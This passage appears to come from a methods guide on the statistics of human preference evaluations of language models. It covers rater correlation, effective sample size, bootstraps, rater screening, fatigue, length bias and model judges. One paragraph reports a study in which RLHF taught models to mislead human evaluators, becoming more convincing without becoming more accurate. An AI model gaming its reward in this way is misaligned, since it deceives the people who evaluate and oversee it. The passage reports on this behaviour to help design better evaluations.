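Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, drew many smaller studies from real ratings and checked how often a repeat preserved all the significant differences between systems. Professional translators had scored the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems on 181 documents, with three raters per document. At every size they tried, rating $n$ documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating $n/2$ documents twice each. The raters were experts, and the researchers warn that the balance between rater noise and document noise may differ in other tasks.

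### Why some comparisons still need two raters

A study with only one rater per prompt, like the SFT comparisons in the DPO study, gives no estimate of rater agreement, and therefore none of the prompt correlation, the accuracy of its raters or the spread of reward gaps.

Estimating an agreement rate $A$ with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 5 points takes $1.96^2 A(1-A)/0.05^2$ comparisons with two raters each. That is about 350 comparisons if agreement is 65 percent, 323 if it is 70 percent and 289 if it is 75 percent, so even the smallest of these requires 578 judgments. A study with only 300 judgments has to accept a wider interval. It could assign two raters to each of 60 comparisons chosen at random and one rater to each of the other 180. Its effective sample size would then be 270 before rater effects, and the interval for agreement would be about plus or minus 12 points. Assigning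 two raters to 80 comparisons instead would narrow the interval to plus or minus 10 points and lower the effective sample size to 261.

The comparisons judged by two raters must be a random sample. If the researcher sends only the hard cases to a second rater, the agreement rate applies only to hard cases.

A team that runs many studies of the same kind can pool the doubled comparisons. Six studies with 60 each would give 360, enough for the 5-point interval if the models are about equally far apart in all of them.

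### Why other studies recommend ten or more ratings per item

Some recent work seems to recommend the opposite. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest adequate budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) calls the usual three to five raters insufficient. It compares the choice between more items and more raters per item to judging a restaurant by having 1,000 people each try one meal or having 20 people try the same 50 meals.

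These studies answer a different question. They compare two models that label items, for example by marking comments as toxic, and score each model by how well its labels match people's. Some scores compare a model's output with the full spread of opinion on each item. If 60 percent of people call a comment toxic, a single rating puts that share at 100 percent or 0 percent, just as it would for a comment on which everyone agrees. The researcher needs more ratings of the same comment to estimate the 60 percent.

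A win rate is an average over all prompts, and a single verdict on each of many prompts estimates it without bias.

The results of *Forest vs Tree* fit this explanation. The paper simulated labelling studies modelled on five real datasets to find the smallest total number of ratings needed to reliably distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. When models were scored by accuracy against the majority label, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. When they were scored by total variation, which measures the distance between two distributions of opinion, the best number of ratings per item ranged from 40 to 240.

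Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* Measures of average error improved with up to 100 ratings per item, but "wins", the share of items on which one model comes closer than the other to people's average rating, improved more with extra items. They explain that small changes in an item's ratings often leave its winner unchanged. The evidence on wins is mixed, since *Forest vs Tree* found that the measure did best with 20 to 80 ratings per item on three of its five datasets. Wins also requires a good estimate of what people think of each item, which a side-by-side human study doesn't need because the rater picks the winner directly.

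Many ratings per prompt make sense when the researcher wants a result for each prompt. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) collected about five ratings per dialogue to get dependable scores for individual dialogues, since each added rater makes the averaged score more reliable. A team also needs many ratings per prompt if it wants to know which prompts divide users or which ones the new model answers badly.

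### How many raters

Raters usually cost much more than prompts, so small studies tend to have hundreds of prompts and a handful of raters. When one rater judges 50 prompts, the formula for variance inflation multiplies the rater correlation by 49, so this correlation can matter even though it is much smaller than the prompt correlation and easy to ignore.

In a side-by-side study, the rater correlation $\rho_r$ reflects how much raters differ in their personal win rates. A rater's personal win rate is the share of all prompts on which that person would choose the new model. If personal win rates have a standard deviation of $\tau$, then $\rho_r = \tau^2/[w(1-w)]$. Near an even split, a correlation of 0.02 means that personal win rates typically differ from the average by 7 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.05 means they differ by 11.

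| Raters | Judgments each | Effective size, correlation 0.02 | Effective size, correlation 0.05 | False alarms at 0.05 if the test ignores raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 152 | 87 | 29% |
| 12 | 25 | 203 | 136 | 19% |
| 30 | 10 | 254 | 207 | 10% |
| 100 | 3 | 288 | 273 | 6% |

All four rows have 300 judgments, each on its own prompt (arithmetic). The last column gives the chance that an ordinary test at the 5 percent level finds a significant difference between two equally good models. The test underestimates the standard error by a factor of the square root of the inflation, so it finds false differences too often.

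Collecting more judgments from the same raters soon stops helping. As each rater's workload grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of raters divided by $\rho_r$. Six raters at a correlation of 0.05 provide at most the equivalent of 120 independent judgments, even if each of them judges 10,000 prompts. At that workload, the six raters' personal win rates are known almost exactly, and the remaining uncertainty is about how other people would judge.

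This limit sets a minimum number of raters for any target. Detecting a 5-point margin takes 785 independent judgments, which requires at least 40 raters at a correlation of 0.05. Forty raters would each have to judge about 1,000 prompts, but 19 each is enough with 80 raters.

### What simulations found

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how much ignoring raters harms an evaluation. They first surveyed 58 papers on summarization systems, containing 95 human evaluations, and found a full description of how the work was divided among annotators for only 26. They then had 60 crowdworkers score summaries of 100 news articles for coherence and for repetition, with each worker handling a block of five articles. They used these scores to build a statistical model of how annotators and articles vary.

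To count false alarms, the researchers set the true difference between systems to zero in the model and simulated thousands of studies, each with 100 articles and three scores per summary. When only three annotators scored all the summaries, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40 percent of the simulated studies, eight times the intended 5 percent. With 60 annotators, as in the researchers' own study, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. It was correct only when each annotator judged a single article and the researchers averaged the scores for each article.

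In a side-by-side study where three raters each judge the same 100 prompts, a rater correlation of about 0.04 would be enough to raise the false-alarm rate to 40 percent (arithmetic). This is some evidence that the correlations in the table are realistic, though coherence scores on a seven-point scale may behave differently from preferences.

A correct analysis removes the false alarms but lowers the study's power. Steen and Markert varied the number of annotators from 3 to 75, keeping the number of articles and scores fixed, and found that power was much lower with few annotators. They also compared designs with the same total number of judgments. Power was always higher when each annotator scored a separate set of articles than when several annotators scored the same ones, and the difference was largest in small studies. They caution that their power figures are useful only for comparing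 designs, because the figures are based on the effects observed in their own data and are probably too high.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, reanalysed the labelling datasets with each rater's identity included. Their earlier simulations had treated every rating as coming from a new person. In one dataset, of social media comments labelled for toxicity, the same raters had annotated each batch of 20 comments. When the simulation ignored this, 500 ratings were enough to tell the better model from the worse one by accuracy, wins, recall or KL-divergence, but 2,500 were needed when it resampled whole batches with their raters. The number needed rose from 500 to 1,000 for three other measures, and from 1,000 to 2,500 for precision.

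The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried only certain budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true requirement could have been anywhere from 250 to 500 before and from 1,000 to 2,500 after, so the increase is between twofold and tenfold.

They also used a set of 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 raters had labelled for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation did not account for who gave each rating and 0.045 when it did. They conclude that dataset builders should consider more annotators per item. In that dataset, however, every rater labels every item, so adding raters per item also adds raters to the study. A win-rate study can add raters without adding ratings per prompt by giving each person different prompts.

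### Dividing the work

*Equal workloads.* If raters do unequal amounts of work, the formula still holds with $m_r$ replaced by the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total. Suppose one of 12 raters makes 135 of 300 judgments and the other 11 make 15 each. At a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 68, compared with 136 under equal workloads. Averaging the 12 raters' personal win rates raises it to about 110. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, although only their English–German data supported this. In their English–Chinese data, uneven workloads gave more stable rankings, which they attribute to an unusual pattern in which raters disagreed on single documents but agreed overall.

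Riley and colleagues found that rankings were far more stable when one rater scored every system's translation of a document. For English–German they were about twice as stable as without this rule. A harsh rater then marks all the systems down equally. In a side-by-side comparison the same rater always judges both outputs, which is one reason to prefer it to separate scores.

*How many judgments per person.* Recruiting and instructing a rater costs time as well, so one judgment per person is rarely sensible. If recruiting a person costs as much as $c$ judgments, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is about

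$$m_r = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho_r}{\rho_r}}$$

judgments each. If $c$ is 10, this gives 14 judgments per person at a correlation of 0.05 and 22 at 0.02.

When $\rho_p$ is 0.28 and $\rho_r$ is 0.05, the effective sample size of 300 judgments depends on how they are divided. If 12 raters make 25 judgments each, with two judgments on each of 150 prompts, the inflation is 1 + 0.28 + 1.20 = 2.48 and the effective sample size is 121. If 30 raters make 10 judgments each, on 240 prompts of which 60 have two raters, the inflation is 1 + 0.11 + 0.45 = 1.56 and the effective sample size is 192.

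### A mixed-effects logistic model

The analysis also has to take account of both groupings. One way is to extend the Bradley-Terry model with a term for each prompt and each rater. If $P$ is the chance that rater $r$ prefers the new model's output on prompt $i$, then

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \mu + u_i + v_r + \beta x$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward gap, $u_i$ is how far prompt $i$ departs from it and $v_r$ is how far rater $r$ leans towards the new model. $u_i$ and $v_r$ come from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations $s_p$ and $s_r$, which are estimated from the data. The last term allows for any tendency to choose whichever output comes first, with $x$ equal to +½ if the new model's output was first and −½ if it was second.

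The researcher needs a table with one row per judgment, listing the rater, prompt, order and verdict. Standard software fits the statistical model, and comparing the fit with and without $\mu$ tests whether the two language models are equally good. Steen and Markert use a version for scores, which allows annotators to differ both in harshness and in which system they favour. Harshness doesn't affect a side-by-side study because each verdict is already a comparison, so $v_r$ covers only differences in which system raters favour. Card and colleagues simulate power from a similar model.

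To convert $\mu$ back into a win rate, we divide it by $\sqrt{1 + \pi(s_p^2 + s_r^2)/8}$ and then apply the logistic function. This is the earlier correction for spread, extended to cover raters as well as prompts.

If every prompt has only one judgment, the model can't separate $u_i$ from ordinary chance, so the researcher should leave $u_i$ out. Steen and Markert do the same when annotators share no articles.

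### A bootstrap over raters and prompts

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many artificial datasets from the real one and recalculating the result each time. It needs no normal distributions. The version that respects both groupings, known as the pigeonhole bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw as many raters as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
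2. Draw as many prompts as the study had in the same way, independently of the raters.
3. Weight each judgment by the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn.
4. Calculate the win rate from the weighted judgments.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of the win rates is the confidence interval.

Resampling both raters and prompts suits data in which most raters judged most prompts, like the 350 conversations. In a small win-rate study, where each prompt has one or two judgments, it makes the interval too wide. Each round includes a judgment only if it draws both that judgment's rater and its prompt, so about 60 percent of the judgments drop out, and the variance from noise in individual verdicts is counted three times. For the design with 12 raters and 150 prompts, the bootstrap would use an effective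 variance inflation of 4.48 instead of 2.48. Because the interval's width grows with the square root of the inflation, it would be about a third too wide.

A better method for sparse data runs three simpler bootstraps and combines their variances. The researcher resamples raters, each with all their judgments, then prompts, each with all their judgments, and finally single judgments. The variance of the win rate is

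$$V = V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{prompts}} - V_{\text{judgments}}$$

The subtraction is needed because the other two variances both include the noise in individual verdicts. If each prompt has one judgment, resampling raters alone is enough.

Resampling the ratings within each prompt while ignoring who gave them doesn't solve the problem. This method produced the lower p-values and smaller budgets in the 2026 study by Pandita and colleagues.

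Steen and Markert offer a simpler alternative for researchers who plan ahead. Each group of raters judges prompts that no other group sees, and the researcher calculates one win rate per group. These win rates are independent, so an ordinary test on them is valid.

### Fewer than about ten raters

All of these methods must estimate from the study itself how much raters differ, and a handful of raters is too few to do this precisely. With six raters, the true standard deviation of their personal win rates could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed one.

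A mixed-effects model may estimate the variance between raters as zero even when raters differ. If six raters judge 50 prompts each and the true correlation between judgments by the same rater is 0.02, this happens in about 22 percent of studies, by a calculation from the chi-squared distribution. The analysis then gives the same result as one that ignores raters, but the researcher may still report that the model accounted for them.

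The bootstrap has a similar weakness. It draws from the same six people, so it never produces a set of raters more varied than the real one. With six raters, its interval is about 30 percent too narrow, and a test based on it gives a false positive about 13 percent of the time. The rate is still about 10 percent with ten raters and 6 percent with thirty, so ten is a rough minimum and does not guarantee an accurate test.

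The usual way to allow for the poorly known variance is to calculate one win rate per rater and run a t-test on those few numbers. With six raters, this raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 2.57 standard errors. At a rater correlation of 0.05, six raters with 50 judgments each can then detect a margin of about 19 points, rather than the 15 calculated from an effective sample size of 87.

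A team that can't find more raters can narrow its claim to the ones it has. An analysis that accounts for prompts but leaves out the rater term gives a valid interval for how these six people would judge more prompts of the same kind. It gives no information about how anyone else would judge them.

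## Choosing raters and keeping their judgments reliable

Adding raters makes a win-rate estimate more precise, but only for the kind of people the researcher recruited. Three hundred students and three hundred nurses could each produce a narrow confidence interval, and the two intervals might not overlap. A researcher therefore has to decide whose preferences to measure, and then keep those raters judging carefully until the last comparison.

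### Whose preferences the win rate describes

Colleagues and students are the cheapest raters. The DPO study's volunteers were mostly computer scientists at Stanford, so its 58 percent win rate reflects how technically trained readers judge summaries of Reddit posts. Raters from the same department may also know what the researchers hope to find.

Crowd workers do short paid tasks through online marketplaces. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare answers to general-knowledge questions. A win rate from such raters reflects the judgments of people who are paid by the task and don't need the answers themselves.

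Vendor staff do this work for longer and get more training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used labelers from a freelancing site and two labeling companies. Of the 21 who answered an optional survey, 45 percent were American, 30 percent were Filipino, about 85 percent had a university degree, and none were 60 or older.

Vendor staff often supply the training data too, which creates a second problem. In 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with raters from the vendor that helped train it. A high win rate then shows that the model learned to match those raters' verdicts, including any quirks it learned to exploit. Ouyang and colleagues checked their InstructGPT results with labelers who had produced no training data. These labelers ranked the models much as the training labelers did, but both groups came from the same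 vendors.

Domain experts can judge work that other people can't. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers compared legal documents written by a language model. Their verdicts reflect what lawyers consider good legal work, but a client who has to act on the document might choose differently.

Self-selected users, such as visitors to Chatbot Arena, judge answers to their own prompts. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, they don't have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. But they are people who enjoy testing chatbots, and each judges by their own standard.

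The instructions given to raters also change the result. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when they made training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the same people could prefer different answers in each.

### Screening raters for agreement

Many teams keep only the raters who agree with the researchers. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues gave new labelers paid training on a shared set of summary comparisons. For some of these, the labelers learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later fired the lowest performers. Labelers also discussed difficult comparisons with the researchers in a chat room, in office hours and sometimes on video calls.

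Labelers whom the researchers had selected and coached agreed with them 77 ± 2 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another slightly less often, 73 percent of the time, though the difference could be due to chance.

The InstructGPT team said in 2022 that it screened raters for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists agreement with the researchers among the criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes how the researchers labeled a small sample themselves and kept the labelers who agreed with them most. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) treats agreement with experts as a standard criterion and adds that raters can still disagree with one another after screening.

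Screening raters by their agreement with the researchers improves a study by removing careless people, but it also removes careful people whose tastes differ from the researchers'. Suppose the new model writes detailed answers and the old one writes brief answers. Sixty percent of users always prefer detail, 40 percent always prefer brevity, and the researchers prefer brevity. If the screening test passes 90 percent of the people who like brief answers and 10 percent of those who like detail, then out of every 100 people screened, 36 who prefer brevity and 6 who prefer detail will join the panel. The new model's expected win rate falls from 60 percent among all users to about 14 percent (6/42) on the panel.

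| | Unscreened raters | Screened raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer brief answers | 40% | 86% |
| Agreement between two raters | 52% | 76% |
| Win rate of the detailed model | 60% | 14% |

Agreement is 24 points higher in the second study, but the model that most users prefer now loses. A reader who saw only the agreement rates would trust the second study more.

The two historical cases show less benefit from screening than its popularity suggests. InstructGPT's unscreened labelers agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones, and Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out judgments from workers with poor agreement did not improve their reward model.

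A screening test can remove careless raters without selecting for particular tastes if every question has an answer that anyone can verify. For example, one of two summaries might name the wrong person or stop mid-sentence, which a careful reader would notice whatever style they prefer.

### Fatigue

There is little direct evidence on how tiredness affects preference judgments, and the most detailed recent figures come from a different task, sentiment labeling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native Setswana speakers, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, and the software recorded the time of every label.

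Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, so with five labels, raw agreement fell from about 94 to 68 percent. The students also gave longer runs of the same label, averaging about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training and between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students and weak for the third.

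The students' faster labeling did not explain the decline in agreement. The typical gap between labels shrank from about 20 seconds to under 9, but mostly between the first two batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students had stopped speeding up.

Abdulmumin and colleagues found a stronger pattern in the timing. When all three students labeled a tweet within one minute, kappa was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The later batches, which ran into tests and deadlines, were also spread over more days, so it's unclear whether tiredness or scheduling explains the lower agreement. A kappa of 0.98 is surprisingly high for a task where the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but students labeling the same tweets at the same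 time may have talked to each other.

The only source with hourly figures for how fast preference judgments get worse is weak. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five. One group chose between two answers, one used a five-point scale, and one used Du's proposed method, with sliders for support and opposition. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour in the first group, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third, but gives no margins of error and doesn't define "quality". If 0.08 means eight points of agreement, the first group's agreement of 0.67 would drop to the level of coin tosses in about two hours. With only five people in each group, one tired annotator could account for the whole difference between groups.

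Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence against a slow drift in labelers' preferences. To check for this, they included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, their baseline model and human writers, in most batches. The share of verdicts for each source stayed about the same, within noise. This check covers the project as a whole and would not reveal a decline in the quality of judgments within one long afternoon.

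The effect of a decline in agreement is easier to calculate than its likelihood. Under the latent-truth model, if fatigue lowers agreement from 75 to 65 percent, a margin of 8 points shrinks to 6.2, and the study needs two thirds more judgments to detect it.

### Errors that more judgments do not remove

A tired rater who guesses produces random error, which shrinks the margin, and a larger study can make up for it. Systematic error pushes verdicts in one direction. If raters decide a share $c$ of verdicts by guessing, and some habit favors the new model by $b$, a true margin of $m$ gives an expected win rate of

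$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-c)\,m + b$$

More judgments narrow the interval around $w$, which still includes $b$.

Position bias is the easiest of these habits to handle. Koo and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of answers in both orders and measured how often a worker chose the first position both times and how often the last. The larger of these two shares was 20 percent, compared with about 25 percent for random choice. A model that always appeared in the favored position would gain half the difference between the shares, which ranges from zero if the other share was also 20 percent to 10 points if it was zero. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this risk to anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on whatever one sees first. Random order turns position bias into random error, because a rater who always clicks on the left then votes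 for each model about half the time.

Other people's opinions can also influence raters. Koo and colleagues added a made-up statement to some comparisons, such as that 85 percent of people preferred one of the two systems. Workers sided with the statement 47 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Random choice is a loose benchmark, since workers don't choose at random, but vote counts and model names are easy to hide.

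Shuffling the answers' positions can't remove a bias towards a feature of the answers themselves, such as length, which is the same on either side of the screen. Koo and colleagues' crowd workers chose the longer answer only 52 percent of the time. The lawyers in JudgmentBench behaved very differently.

### JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues tested whether lawyers could recognize differences in quality that the researchers had created. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt set the level for six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. They generated 50 versions at each level for every task, so two lawyers rarely saw the same texts.

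The lawyers, who had a median of 10 years' experience, scored each document against a checklist on some tasks and compared documents in pairs on others. In 1,530 comparisons, they chose the document from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval of 62.2 to 71.5 percent. The checklist scores ranked the better document first 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring a document took a median of 4.7 minutes, versus 1.9 minutes for comparing a pair.

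The interval is about twice as wide as 1,530 independent judgments would give, so the verdicts were about as informative as 390 independent ones. If each lawyer made 30 comparisons, the rater correlation works out to about 0.10. That is twice the higher value in the previous section's tables, though unequal workloads would lower the estimate.

The most experienced lawyers were the least likely to choose the "better" document. Lawyers with up to seven years in practice chose it about 74 percent of the time, while those with 20 or more years chose it 55.7 percent of the time. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this is weak evidence, but it raises the question of what the other lawyers were responding to.

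The lawyers may have been favoring length. The higher-level document was longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always chose the longer one would have scored almost perfectly. The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. They kept the excellent document the same but had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent, with an interval of 11 to 41 points for the drop.

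To divide the effect, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

This gives $L$ = 13.3 points for length and $Q$ = 7.0 points for everything else. If the documents had been equally long, the excellent one would have won about 57 percent of the time.

Bias does not account for all of the 13 points. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and rewriting a document to a target length may have changed its quality in other ways. The size of the difference in length mattered little in the original comparisons, where the better document won 64.0 percent of the time when the lengths were closest and 65.7 percent when they were furthest apart. This is consistent with lawyers noticing which document is longer but not by how much.

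Suppose two models are equally good, and the new one writes the longer answer on 65 percent of prompts. If the length effect is 13.3 points and entirely bias, the new model wins 54 percent of judgments (0.65 × 63.3 + 0.35 × 36.7). With 300 judgments, the new model would wrongly appear significantly better about 28 percent of the time, and with 3,000 this would happen about 99 percent of the time.

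The researcher can check whether length is influencing raters by reporting how often each model wrote the longer answer, and the new model's win rate separately for prompts where its answer was longer and where it was shorter. If the new model wins only when its answer is longer, the overall win rate may mostly reflect length.

### Confident answers and hurried verdicts

Raters may also mistake good writing for accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues review psychological research showing that people tend to judge statements as true when they are easy to read. Raters who like a text overall then give it higher scores on separate qualities, including factual accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used opinion scales to rate whether outputs were correct and complete. They recommend splitting an answer into individual facts and checking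 each one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether preference optimization makes this worse. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and their verdicts were compared with known answers. After RLHF, people accepted the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 percent on programming problems. A win-rate study under the same conditions could report an improvement in a model that had only become more convincing. Raters can't see this kind of reward hacking, so adding more raters with the same time limit would repeat the error.

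The lawyers in JudgmentBench could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison, but the median was under two. Each task's three comparisons reused the same three documents, so a typical lawyer spent about six minutes on texts that together probably ran to several thousand words (an estimate from the published length ratios and gaps), which is too little time to read them closely. The better document won 70.8 percent of the time in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9 percent in the faster half. Reading times weren't randomly assigned, so some of that gap may come from differences between tasks or lawyers.

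A study of answers that contain checkable claims needs to give raters enough time, access to sources and a question about errors separate from the preference question. If the budget doesn't allow this, the researcher can still report the win rate as a measure of which answer people like after a quick look. Elangovan and colleagues note that appearance influences users most in one-off tests and matters much less once they have used a product for a while.

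### Control comparisons with a known answer

In a control comparison, the researcher already knows which output is better. Such comparisons can show whether a rater is paying attention, whether raters' standards change during the study, and whether the study could have detected a difference. Stiennon and colleagues' repeated comparisons tested whether standards changed. In the DPO study, a deliberately poor high-temperature version of PPO tested whether the study could detect a difference. That version lost 83 percent of its comparisons, so the volunteers were clearly reading the summaries.

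JudgmentBench shows two mistakes in designing controls. The first is making them too hard. Lawyers who took the task seriously still chose the lower-level document a third of the time, so you can learn almost nothing about a rater from one wrong verdict. The next table compares controls as hard as JudgmentBench's with controls that a careful rater gets right 95 percent of the time, such as a sound answer next to one that belongs to a different prompt. The values are calculated from the binomial distribution, with five controls per rater.

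| Controls | Rule for excluding a rater | Careful raters excluded | Coin-tossers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (66.9% correct) | Three or more wrong | 21% | 50% |
| Easy (95% correct) | Two or more wrong | 2% | 81% |

Screening raters with hard controls would remove a fifth of the good raters and keep half of the guessers. The controls are still useful for judging the whole study, because their pooled win rate shows how large a difference these raters can detect. If a deliberately better output wins only 55 percent of the time, an even result between the two main models is weak evidence that they are equally good.

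The second mistake is to make the better output longer in every control, because a rater who always picks the longer output would then pass them all. In at least half the controls, the better output should be the shorter one. The main win rate excludes control verdicts.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Control items can't show whether a person rather than a language model gave the verdict. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, that 33 to 46 percent of the 44 crowd workers in their test used a language model to write a summary. Raters who only have to click on the better of two answers are less tempted to use one, but pasting both answers into a chatbot is also easy. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a software agent that answered questionnaires and passed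 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. This shows that the checks are weak, but not how many paid raters use such agents.

If some raters paste the answers into a chatbot, the study partly measures a model judge's preferences, and this is hard to detect from the agreement rate. Suppose people agree with each other 65 percent of the time, a chatbot matches a person 68 percent of the time, and 30 percent of raters paste everything into the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict. Agreement then rises only from 65 to about 69 percent (0.49 × 0.65 + 0.42 × 0.68 + 0.09 × 1). A small study, unlike a large one, can guard against this by holding sessions in person or over video. Where that is impossible, the researcher can show the answers as images, ask raters afterwards whether they used a chatbot, and promise that admitting it won't affect their pay.

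### A session protocol

No experiment has established the best session length, so the numbers below are cautious choices for comparing short answers. They assume about 45 seconds per comparison, the average in Du's two-choice group.

1. **Write the rules down first.** Before anyone judges anything, record which population the raters stand for, the exact question, the rule for ties, the planned number of judgments and the rules for excluding raters.
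2. **Practice.** Give each rater five practice comparisons with errors that anyone can verify, and explain the answers. Don't coach raters on matters of taste.
3. **Keep sessions to about half an hour.** That allows 40 comparisons, including five controls, with a break of a few minutes after the twentieth. For longer answers, keep the time fixed and reduce the number. At the lawyers' pace of two minutes, half an hour covers 15 comparisons, and a careful reader may need longer. Finish the whole study within a few days, since Abdulmumin and colleagues also recommend a fixed time window for each batch.
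4. **Randomize twice.** Give each rater the prompts in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always fall on the same prompts. For each rater, put the new model's answer on the left in half the comparisons, chosen at random. Hide model names and other people's verdicts.
5. **Spread the controls.** Place at least two of the five after the break. Comparing the pass rates before and after it, pooled over all raters, gives a rough test for fatigue.
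6. **Log everything.** Save the time, the position of each answer, the place in the session and the length of both answers for every verdict.
7. **Exclude only by the written rules.** Remove raters who fail two or more easy controls, or who choose the same side 12 or more times in a row. Because the sides are random, a careful rater does the latter in fewer than 1 percent of 40-comparison sessions (arithmetic). Never exclude someone for disagreeing with the other raters or with the researchers.

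The last rule keeps the researcher's hopes from biasing the result. Suppose 12 raters judge 25 comparisons each between two equally good models, and the researcher, after seeing the results, finds a reason to drop the rater who liked the new model least. The new model's expected win rate rises from 50 to about 51.5 percent, an increase of about half a standard error. Reporting the win rate with and without the excluded raters shows how much the exclusions mattered.

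## Adding model judgments and stopping early

Careful rating sessions make each human judgment more reliable, but a study with 300 judgments still can't reliably detect a margin below about 8 points. A researcher can get more from the same budget by combining the human judgments with thousands of cheap ones from a model judge, or by stopping collection once the result is clear.

### Correcting a model judge with human verdicts

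Many studies, such as the DPO study, use people only to check a model judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that researchers discard the human ratings after this check. High agreement with people does little to rule out a biased judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that matches people on 85 percent of comparisons can still misstate a win rate by 15 points in either direction, because all its errors may favor the same model.

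Prediction-powered estimation keeps the human verdicts in the result. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) explains the idea simply: a small amount of human data measures the judge's bias, and the researcher then subtracts that bias from the judge's results. For a win rate, people and the judge both label $n$ comparisons, and the judge alone labels $N$ more from the same pool. Let $h$ be 1 if a person prefers the new model and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be the same for the judge. The estimated win rate is

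$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} (h - j)$$

The first term is the judge's win rate on the large set, and the second is the average amount by which people differ from the judge. The variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-j)}{n}$$

With a large $N$ the first part almost vanishes, but the second can be larger than the variance of the human verdicts alone. If the judge matches people 70 percent of the time and verdicts are balanced, $h-j$ is +1 or −1 on 30 percent of comparisons, so its variance is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for $h$ alone. Adding thousands of model verdicts then makes the estimate worse, and 272 human judgments give only the precision of 227 used alone. By the same arithmetic, this plain version helps only when the judge matches people more than 75 percent of the time.

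A weight $\lambda$ on the judge fixes this:

$$\hat{w}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_N - \bar{j}_n)$$

Here $\bar{h}_n$ is the human win rate, and the bracket is the model judge's win rate on the large set minus its win rate on the comparisons people rated. With balanced verdicts, the best weight is $r/(1+n/N)$, where $r$ is the correlation between human and model verdicts.

In the DPO study, DPO won 58 percent of the volunteers' verdicts against PPO and 47 percent of GPT-4's under the simple prompt. Suppose GPT-4 had judged 5,000 more comparisons and DPO had won 44 percent of them. The volunteers' sample would then probably have been slightly favorable to DPO. The plain version gives 44 + (58 − 47) = 55 percent. GPT-4 matched the volunteers 70 percent of the time, which makes the weight about 0.4. The weighted version gives 58 − 0.4 × (47 − 44) = 56.8 percent.

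### How much the model judgments add

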